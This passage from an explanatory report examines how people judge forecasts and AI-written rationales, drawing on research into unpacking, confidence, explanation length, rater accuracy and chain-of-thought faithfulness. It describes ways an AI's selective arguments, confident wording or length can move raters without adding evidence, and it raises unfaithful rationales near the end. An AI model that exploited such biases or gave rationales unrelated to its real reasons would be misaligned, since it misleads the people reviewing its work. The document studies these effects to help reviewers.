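A description can also become more detailed without narrowing the event. "Colds halve because of a spray, a vaccine, cleaner air or anything else" covers the same futures as "colds halve", so it should have the same probability, but people often judge the longer description more probable. To explain this, *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions, not to the events themselves. A description's support, s, is how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Listing the possibilities inside a description, which the theory calls *unpacking*, usually increases its support.

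Suppose a reader's support is 2 for "colds halve" and 8 for "colds don't halve." The reader would put the chance of halving at 2/10, or 20%. If the AI listed the spray, the vaccine and cleaner air, and this raised the support for halving to 3, the chance would rise to 3/11, or 27%. If the AI instead listed the ways the project could fail, and this raised the support for not halving to 12, the chance would drop to 2/14, or 14%. The reader's estimate could therefore be 27% or 14% depending on which list the AI gave, even if the reader learned nothing new about colds.

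*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors. Fifty-nine hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option an average of 50%. The others saw a list that also included appendicitis and two more diagnoses. Their estimates for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%, though together these options covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

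In the same paper, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv considered a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, knowing that colleagues were judging others:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

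Only one of these can happen, so the total should be 100%. When medical students judged the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay or of dying there, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This suggests the doctors weren't simply exaggerating whatever they were asked about. The excess appeared when the alternatives to an outcome included several unstated possibilities.

Detail can affect decisions as well as estimates. Twenty percent of students who read that a patient's headache could have many causes, "including sinusitis", recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read a version that also named four other possible causes. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at the same level of detail. The reversal test is consistent with this advice if the case for 50% is as detailed as the case for 7%.

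### Explaining and imagining an outcome

Trying to explain an outcome also makes it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment by Ross and colleagues in which people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then wrote explanations of why a patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or contributed to the Peace Corps. They judged the event more likely after explaining it, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had students imagine Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election to test whether an event seems more likely when it is easier to imagine. Hirt and Markman count this among the studies that found the effect. They also cite an experiment by Anderson in which people who had explained a theory were still more confident in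 it a week later.

Koehler gives a reason for this in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. While they do so, they look for different evidence, interpret it differently, and pay less attention to alternatives. If Koehler is right, any task that involves treating a claim as true should make the claim seem more probable. Reading a rationale closely may be such a task, because it is hard to follow an argument for 7% without supposing for a moment that 7% is right.

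The people in the 1977 experiment wrote their own explanations, whereas a rater reads someone else's. But according to Tešić and Hahn, research has consistently found that providing an explanation for something raises confidence in it, which fits Wong's result on obviousness. The extra confidence would be reasonable if only true claims were easy to explain, but Lazarsfeld's false claims were easy to explain too.

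### When a language model writes the argument

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-written arguments change how plausible people find an answer. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. In its argument against the bedroom, it wrote that many people share one.

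People then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings this way and compared them with 1,000 from an earlier study in which people saw no argument. The table gives the average ratings. The no-argument averages are calculated from the changes reported in the paper.

| Argument shown | Social IQA: correct | Social IQA: wrong | Gap | CommonsenseQA: correct | CommonsenseQA: wrong | Gap |
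|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating whether it was correct or wrong. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs an argument. For example, someone given two reasons why a bedroom is private might start to think of reasons why it isn't.

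People still rated the correct answers higher on average in every condition. But the gap in ratings between correct and wrong answers was smaller whenever people saw an argument, so the ratings were a worse guide to which answers were correct. Showing people both arguments didn't restore the original gap.

Developers also use language models as raters, and the researchers collected 13,600 ratings from 17 models. Arguments in favour of wrong answers raised the models' ratings of those answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. Unlike people, the models also rated correct answers higher after reading an argument for them. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and current ones may react differently.

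The experiment is limited evidence about forecasts. The correct answer to a common-sense question is roughly the one most people find most plausible, so the results show that arguments can move people away from a consensus rather than from a verified fact. The ratings without arguments also came from a separate study, and for Social IQA the overall change after arguments in favour was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069).

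### A rater who sees only one rationale

The rationale for the 7% cold forecast is mostly an argument against colds halving. In Palta's experiment, arguments of this kind lowered the ratings of correct answers by more than a point, though those ratings started high and had more room to fall. In support theory's terms, the AI has unpacked "colds won't halve" into several obstacles and left "colds will halve" as a single phrase. A low number will probably convince a rater who reads only this rationale more than it convinces one who reads an equally detailed account of how the project could succeed.

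The rater can't easily correct for this, because they don't know what they would have thought without the rationale. Discounting every argument wouldn't help, since some of the obstacles are real evidence that should lower the estimate. The rater also can't find out what the AI left out by checking its sources.

The effect on forecasts could be larger or smaller than on common-sense questions. People already know a lot about bedrooms and radios, and a short argument still changed their ratings. A rater who knows little about cold viruses has less knowledge to set against the AI's argument. However, Palta and colleagues point out that facts may limit what anyone can argue in scientific and technical subjects. An AI can always think of a reason why a bedroom might not be private, but it can't honestly cite a successful cold vaccine if none exists.

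## Confidence and length as signs of accuracy

A rater who can't check what an AI writes about cold viruses may judge it by how sure the AI sounds. "Colds will not halve by 2040" sounds more knowledgeable than "it's hard to say, but probably not," which sounds like a guess. Psychologists use the term *confidence heuristic* for people's tendency to take a source's certainty as a sign of its knowledge.

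Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy is reasonable if the source is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and if it has something to lose by being falsely certain. A mechanic who promises that the brakes are fine will lose customers if they fail. A sensible mechanic therefore hedges when unsure, and customers can take the hedging as a sign that the brakes may not be fine.

But confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might once have shown a witness a lineup made up only of suspects. The witness picks one without much confidence, and the officer says the choice was clearly right. By the trial, the witness is sincerely certain, and the jury, which sees only that certainty, may convict an innocent person. An AI's tone may be a poor guide to accuracy for a similar reason, since it depends partly on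 which answers raters approved of during training. If the AI's forecast is about 2040, nobody can check it against the outcome for another fourteen years.

### Why extreme forecasts appeal

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were and, in the third experiment, how many correct judgments the students thought each adviser had made.

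A forecaster who gives more extreme probabilities isn't necessarily right more often. If ten stocks each have a 70% chance of rising, an adviser who says 70% for each and one who says 95% both expect every stock to rise, so they are right equally often. But the 95% forecast gets the better Brier score whenever a stock rises, so a client who judges the advisers one stock at a time will often be more impressed by the worse forecaster.

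*Why is "Quite Certain" More Informative Than "Slight Possibility"?* (Nakamura, 2007) describes a 2001 study in which Keren and Teigen asked people which of two probabilities was more informative. People chose 20% over 40% and 90% over 70%. They also chose 90% over 10%, though the two are equally extreme. Keren and Teigen concluded that people want to learn from a forecast what will happen, and that a high probability comes closest to providing this.

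Nakamura argues that this preference can be rational. On his account, a forecast is informative if it is far from what the listener already believed. If the listener thought the event had probability p and the forecast is q, the distance is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a listener thinks an event is 20% likely, the distance (using natural logarithms) is 0.04 for a forecast of 10%, 0.19 for 50% and 1.36 for 90%. The 90% forecast is by far the most informative because it would change the listener's mind the most. When 149 Japanese students rated how informative various probabilities were, the formula fitted their ratings best if they were assumed to think the events less than 20% likely. A second study, which varied how likely the event was, supported the theory well for ratings of how surprising a forecast was, but less clearly for ratings of how informative it was.

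Even if Nakamura is right, the formula does not account for whether the forecast is well founded. A forecast of 90% is equally far from the listener's 20% whether it comes from a month of research or from a random number generator. A rater who rewards informative forecasts will therefore prefer 95% to 70%, even if the forecaster had no reason for the extra 25 points.

### When a confident source makes a mistake

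People penalize false confidence when they can see it. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

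MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from two further experiments that people treat confidence as a valid cue until they get evidence about how well it matches the source's accuracy. They then ask whether the source was justified in believing what it said, which is roughly what a calibration test does. This suggests that people use the confidence heuristic by default but can drop it.

The correction depends on someone exposing the mistake, though, and may also depend on how the source expressed its confidence. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2018) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed nonverbally. The Mendoza College of Business (2018) quotes Meikle as saying that overconfident candidates who showed their confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted even after people learned that it was excessive. An AI that writes text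 has no posture or tone of voice, but it can write a flat, polished sentence without claiming to be certain. A reader may find it harder to hold that sentence against the AI later than the words "I am 95% sure."

### People don't mind uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found in 11 studies with 4,806 participants that people don't simply prefer certainty. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't object to advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain, so a forecaster who gives honest probabilities doesn't always lose to one who bluffs. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*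 mentions one exception. People didn't like it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

Price and Stone's experiment and Gaertig and Simmons's compared different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Price and Stone's students chose between two advisers who both gave probabilities, and preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with completely certain advice, often about events that nobody could be certain of. Perhaps people like forecasts to be as definite as they can be while remaining believable. Readers also differ, and *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that those who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

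So an adviser might gain influence by admitting uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons tested this in 12 further studies with 17,615 participants, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (2023). People predicted things such as the number of points in a football game, then saw an adviser's estimate and could use it in place of their own. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In the sports studies, adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to use the adviser's number. The effect went in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies.

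Following the advice was usually wise, because the estimates were better than the participants' own. In one baseball study, however, the adviser's estimates were random and less accurate than the participants' own, but the interval still raised the share of choices that went to the adviser from 31% to 35%. In another study, people followed good advice more often than random advice, but the researchers found no sign that the interval's effect depended on the quality of the advice.

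A rater can't treat hedging as a sign of honesty. An AI that adds "between 3% and 15%" to its estimate of 7% may be more convincing than one that gives no range, even if it chose the range as carelessly as the estimate.

### What a model's explanation leaves out

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Researchers can therefore look up the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which they call *model confidence*. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about model confidence users lose as a result.

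In one study, 301 people in the US were each given 40 questions, with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. They estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some of the questions were from multiple-choice exams on subjects such as physics, and others were trivia.

In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, the model's confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75–78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants' confidence was higher for the correct answer only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities were therefore a fairly good indicator of which answers were wrong, but very little of that information reached participants.

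On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. Anyone used to a chatbot that is usually correct would have expected a higher score. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people had such trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

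In a second experiment, the researchers had the models rewrite their explanations to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to be long or short. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. The researchers also tested answers without an explanation, where people saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People believed an answer more when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer, and they believed it least when there was no explanation.

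The longer explanations didn't help participants find the errors. With long explanations, people rated the correct answer in a random pair higher 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they saw no explanation, and the data favoured no real difference. Most participants weren't experts in the subjects, and a physicist might have used the longer text to find a mistake. For everyone else, length made a claim more believable without being evidence for it, as repetition and anagrams did in earlier experiments. Raters of forecast rationales might react to length differently, since a longer rationale can include more sources to check.

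### Whether matching the wording to the model's confidence helps

Steyvers and colleagues then looked at what would happen if a model's responses included "I am not sure" only when its confidence was low, and "I am sure" only when it was high. They kept only the responses from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. With these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

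However, their answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. In both experiments, people accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They could now tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. A reviewer at a foundation may have better options after reading that an AI is unsure of its 7% forecast, because the reviewer can order a second forecast or delay the grant.

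The same words may be a stronger warning in one language than in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, with an expression of certainty or uncertainty in every answer. They also recruited bilingual people, 45 for each language paired with English, and showed them hard geography questions with the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The table shows the results for strongly worded answers, such as "I am 100% sure it is". Multiplying the first two columns gives the study's measure of overreliance risk.

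| Language | People relied on the answer | GPT-4o's answer was wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak, than in English, where about 4% were. But Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, which would reduce any protection the extra hedging gave them. They may have read the hedges as politeness, since hedging is common in polite Japanese.

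Some of these results do not clearly show overreliance. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, and people relied on such answers 66% of the time, which could equally be too little. The accuracy rate also comes from exam questions, while the reliance rate comes from geography trivia. The evidence of overreliance is clearer for the smallest Llama model, because 38% of its strongly worded English answers were wrong.

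Confident wording was also weak evidence of accuracy, or none, depending on the model. In English, GPT-4o got about 81% of all questions right and 89% of those it answered in strong terms, so strong wording was some evidence that its answer was correct. The larger Llama model got 67% of all questions right and 64% of those it answered in strong terms, so a reader who knew which model had answered would learn nothing useful from "I am 100% sure".

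These models date from 2024, and the researchers had to prompt them to express certainty because such models rarely did so on their own. People relied on plain answers ("The answer is…") even more than on strongly worded ones. Telling a model to avoid phrases like "definitely" may therefore help little if it writes plain assertions instead.

Numbers avoid the problem of translating "I think", but they can also depend on how the question is worded. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance that a plan would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%, but the total was higher for 14 of the models, by an average of 4 to 17 points, and lower for two Claude models. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the excess as optimism, but a model would also produce it by overrating whichever outcome the question mentioned, as the doctors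 in Tel Aviv did. In either case, a reviewer could get two different estimates of the same risk from a model such as GPT-5.4, whose totals averaged 110%. The discrepancy disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate. Developers can train models to give better-calibrated probabilities, but without that training, asking for a percentage may only make a poor estimate look exact.

### An overconfident assistant that helped

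*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an overconfident AI makes people's forecasts worse. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of that year and could consult an AI assistant. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow the practices of superforecasters. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

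The researchers also asked both versions of GPT-4 Turbo for their own forecasts. The table shows the error of these forecasts, followed by the average error of the people in each group. The researchers measured people's errors in units of the control group's standard deviation, after trimming extreme values.

| Quantity | Good assistant's own forecast | Overconfident assistant's own forecast | People's error: control | People's error: good assistant | People's error: overconfident assistant |
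|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

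The overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse than the good assistant's on all six questions. Yet its users had errors 28% lower than the control group's, while the good assistant's users had errors 24% lower. The difference between the two assistants' users was not statistically significant.

Much of this came from the bitcoin question, which asked for the network's *hash rate*, a measure of computing power that is in the hundreds of millions in the units used. Many participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. People with the overconfident assistant gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference. This is probably the fairer comparison, but the researchers chose it after seeing the data.

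The overconfident assistant still helped. Most people have little idea how many commercial flights operate on a given day, and an estimate that is 46% too high is much better than one that is wrong by a factor of ten. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through the numbers with a capable model may itself have helped.

The result doesn't show that confidence is harmless. The instructions changed overconfidence and the neglect of base rates together. Everyone in the experiment also worked with an AI, so the overconfident assistant might be worse than none. It may also harm groups while helping individuals. Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast in each group, and without the bitcoin question the medians had an average error of 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. People who guess badly on their own tend to miss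 in different directions, so the median removes much of their error, but it can't remove an error they all got from the same assistant. But with the bitcoin question included, the overconfident group had the best medians, so this evidence is weak too.

How much the user already knows probably matters as well. The overconfident assistant's users did worse than the control group on only one question, the exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar. Anyone can look up the current rate, and someone who starts from it loses more accuracy by following a forecast that is 70% too high.

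## Ratings of explanations compared with what happened

Most of the experiments so far used trivia, exam questions or single sentences. To measure how well people can judge a forecast by its rationale, researchers need a large set of forecasts with written rationales, ratings of those rationales, and known outcomes. Forecasting tournaments can provide all of this.

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied explanations from a forecasting tournament on world affairs. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Entrants gave probabilities for events such as the resumption of six-party talks with North Korea, and could explain their reasons. The researchers kept the first rationale each person wrote on each yes-or-no question, provided it had at least ten words. Many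 shorter ones were stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times. This left 55,463 rationales, half of them no longer than 35 words.

### Sixty patterns of reasoning

The researchers described sixty patterns that a rationale might contain, and predicted whether each would go with more accurate forecasts, less accurate ones or neither. "Statistical reasoning", for example, means using past cases or data, perhaps to work out a base rate. "Extreme confidence" means saying that an event will or won't happen, or that the outcome is nearly certain. The researchers gave GPT-4o each rationale with its question and forecast, and it scored every pattern as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). Scoring the whole set cost about $400.

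To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the crowd, the median of the previous eleven forecasts. If the crowd said 60%, the forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the crowd would score 0.16 and the forecaster 0.04, putting the forecaster 0.12 ahead. Comparing forecasters with the crowd prevents them from looking skilful just because they answered easy questions.

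A statistical method called LASSO then weighted the patterns to best predict accuracy and dropped those that added too little. It kept 19 of the 50 patterns that were common enough to use. A rationale scored higher if it fitted the probability the forecaster gave, and lower if the forecaster showed extreme confidence or looked only for evidence on one side.

When the researchers applied the weights to rationales they had held back, the score had a correlation of .19 with accuracy. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The correlation was .06 for older software that analyses word choice and sentence complexity.

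A correlation of .19 is low, but luck limits how well any measure can predict the accuracy of a single forecast. Averaging over many questions removes much of that luck. Among people who had explained at least ten forecasts in a season, the correlation between their rationale scores and their accuracy was .51.

If a forecaster has a track record, it is better evidence about them than their rationales are. In a comparison across seasons, people's accuracy in one season had a correlation of .70 with their accuracy in the next, while the score based on their rationales had a correlation of .55. For single forecasts, the rationale was slightly more useful than the track record (.16 against .13).

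### Human ratings against the fitted score

In the tournament's last season, the organisers asked forecasters on a separate platform to rate the usefulness of some of the rationales from 1 to 5. The raters had already forecast the same questions and had a checklist of good practice from the tournament's training, such as comparing the event with similar past cases, so they were probably better prepared than most people who review an AI's forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with a score whose weights came only from the three earlier seasons.

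They then repeated the comparison on forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute study whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. Participants forecast quantities, giving a middle estimate and a range, and later rated how much other people's rationales helped them update their own forecasts. The researchers kept the weights from the old tournament. The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy.

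| | Number compared | Human ratings | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 tournament, single forecasts | 5,190 | .07 | .23 |
| 2011–2015 tournament, forecasters | 141 | .40 | .50 |
| 2025 study, single forecasts | 42,809 | .19 | .16 |
| 2025 study, forecasters | 2,221 | .33 | .46 |

In the old tournament, the ratings accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts (the squared correlation), and the fitted score for about 5%. In the 2025 study, the ratings did slightly better than the score, which suggests that people can learn something from a rationale. The fitted score was better at identifying good forecasters in both datasets, although the difference in the old tournament, which had only 141 forecasters, could be due to chance (p = .097).

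It isn't clear why the ratings improved so much. This may be because the raters were answering a different question. Someone judging whether an explanation helps them update their forecast may look for information they didn't have, rather than reward familiar techniques as someone with a checklist might. But the forecasters, the forecasting questions and the type of forecast had also changed.

The comparison in the old tournament was also unfair to the raters, because they saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. If a rationale described talks with North Korea as unlikely, the raters couldn't tell whether the forecast was 2% or 40%, yet the largest weight in the fitted score was for how well the rationale matched the forecast. A person reviewing the 7% cold forecast sees both the number and the reasons, and might do better than these raters.

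GPT-4o might have had another advantage, since its training data could include what happened in 2011–2015. The 2025 results make this less of a worry, because the fitted score lost little accuracy on questions that resolved long after the model's knowledge cutoff in October 2023.

Ratings in the old tournament were mainly useful for spotting bad forecasts. The researchers sorted the rationales by rating into nine equal groups and compared each group's average accuracy with the crowd's. The lowest-rated group was 0.10 worse than the crowd, and the third-lowest was 0.05 worse. Within the top three groups, ratings had no detectable relationship with accuracy. Ratings like these would give a reviewer some reason to reject the lowest-rated rationales, but no reason to choose one highly rated rationale over another.

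The fitted score had a similar weakness. It separated the worst forecasts from the rest more sharply than the ratings did, but it was less useful for telling the rest apart. In the 2025 study, it barely distinguished between forecasts in the top two-thirds, where the human ratings were still somewhat informative.

### What the raters rewarded

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer AI explanations made answers more believable without helping people find the errors. Karvetski and colleagues found much the same with real forecasts. In the old tournament, the length of a rationale (the square root of its word count) correlated at .62 with its average rating and at −.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. In the 2025 study, length predicted the ratings better than any of the patterns.

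Raters also liked rationales that stated facts, and had better grounds for this, since those rationales tended to come with more accurate forecasts. The same was true of their preference for rationales that were concrete or considered timing. They also gave lower ratings to rationales that relied on gut feeling or oversimplified the question, which tended to come with less accurate forecasts.

But the raters gave these features the wrong weights. The researchers used the same features to fit one model that predicted accuracy and another that predicted ratings, and the weights in the two models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .06. Length had the largest weight in the ratings model and a small negative weight in the accuracy model. Factual content added a lot to a rationale's rating but little to the prediction of accuracy once the model included the other features.

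Extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign in the model of accuracy but had almost no weight in the model of ratings. Raters following the confidence heuristic would have rewarded rationales that said an event "will" happen. These raters seem not to have done so, but they also failed to mark such rationales down.

Weighting features badly can waste most of what a rater has noticed. Suppose a rater notices everything in the fitted score, which has a correlation of .23 with accuracy, but also counts length, which is unrelated to both the score and accuracy. If length gets v times the weight of everything else (with both on the same scale), the correlation between the rating and accuracy is

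.23 / √(1 + v²)

The correlation drops to .16 with v = 1 and to .07 with v = 3, which is the figure for the real raters. That match is a coincidence, because the example is much simpler than what people do, but the example shows how a rater could recognise every sign of a good forecast and still give nearly useless ratings. Reminding this rater that base rates matter wouldn't help much, because the rater would need to learn how much each feature matters, and that takes feedback from resolved questions.

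The raters also disagreed with one another. Among pairs who rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation between their ratings was .33. Pairs agreed 69% of the time on whether to rate a rationale above 3, which was not much better than chance because most ratings fell on the same side of that cutoff.

Adding more raters would not have solved the problem, though. Each rationale had about eleven ratings on average, and averaging cancels much of the disagreement. If r is the correlation between two raters, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings as

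kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 11 and r = .33, the reliability of the average rating is .84, so a second panel of eleven would probably have given similar average ratings. Averaging does not remove preferences that the raters share, such as the one for length. A single reviewer has the same preferences, and their ratings also include the individual variation that averaging reduces. On the same assumptions, one rater's scores would have correlated at about .04 with accuracy.

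### Applying the results to AI-written rationales

People wrote all of these rationales, so the results might not carry over to rationales written by an AI. Only 19% of the rationales in the old tournament used statistical reasoning, so its presence gave readers some information about the writer. A language model can put a base rate in every rationale, whether or not it used one to reach its forecast. If every rationale includes a base rate, its presence no longer helps readers tell good forecasts from bad ones.

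The results are also correlations. Perhaps careful people both mention base rates and make good forecasts, in which case telling a careless person to mention them would change the text without improving the forecast. The tournament gave some randomly chosen forecasters training in probability, and their rationales then showed more statistical reasoning and more facts. This is evidence that people can learn to write this way, but it doesn't establish that doing so makes their forecasts more accurate.

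A developer could still use the method by fitting new weights to an AI's own resolved forecasts. Those weights might stop working once the developer started selecting or training the AI for a high score.

### Research ideas before and after testing

A proposal for an experiment also implies a prediction that a method will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether expert ratings of such proposals still hold after someone carries out the experiments. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. They didn't know whether a person or an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written each idea, and they gave the AI's ideas higher scores.

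For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers could change details of the experiment, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews. The table gives average scores out of 10.

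| | People's ideas: before | People's ideas: after | AI's ideas: before | AI's ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before testing, reviewers rated "effectiveness" by guessing whether the method would beat existing ones; afterwards, they could look at the results. The AI's ideas lost almost two points on effectiveness, while people's ideas barely changed. The AI's ideas also lost significantly more on the other three measures and finished below people's ideas on all four. With so few projects, though, the final differences could be due to chance.

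Stricter reviewing can't explain the result by itself, because it should have lowered the scores of people's ideas by about as much. Reviewers also didn't think the researchers had carried out the AI's ideas less faithfully or written worse code for them. But the researchers spent less time on the AI's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for people's ideas, which might account for some of the gap.

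The written reviews suggest a better explanation. Experts who read only a proposal often assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" about an AI idea, then said the paper would be worth accepting if the experiments worked. After the work was done, almost all reviewers discussed the results. They also noticed problems that readers of the proposals had mostly overlooked, such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with earlier methods.

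Ambitious details had made some of the AI's proposals more attractive. In one, native speakers and cultural experts were to judge the model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the AI's ideas and none of the people's lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Another AI proposal relied on data that didn't exist. But the gap was just as large when Si and colleagues left out the six ideas, so impractical plans for human evaluation explain little of it.

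Within each group, the scores before testing predicted the scores afterwards poorly. For the AI's ideas, the correlation was .17 for effectiveness and −.09 for the overall score. These figures are very imprecise because there were only 24 ideas, and the true correlation for effectiveness could plausibly be anywhere from about −.25 to .54. The experts may therefore have had some ability to pick the better ideas. There is stronger evidence that they overrated the AI's ideas relative to people's.

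Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may have much better ideas. The scores after testing were also opinions, though from people who had seen the results. Still, a reviewer choosing between a human analyst's plan and an AI's should be wary of relying on how promising each sounds, because raters here favoured the AI's ideas before testing but not afterwards.

### Whether a rationale gives the real reasons

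Karvetski and colleagues caution that people may leave out some of their reasons, or add ones they thought of only after deciding. An AI's rationale could have the same faults. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. Faithfulness differs from correctness, since an AI could reach 7% by copying another forecast and then write a sound argument for it.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the evidence a model receives. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast. The model reads news articles supplied with a question, writes out its reasoning (its *chain of thought*), and then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The researchers removed one article at a time and checked whether the probability and the written reasoning changed.

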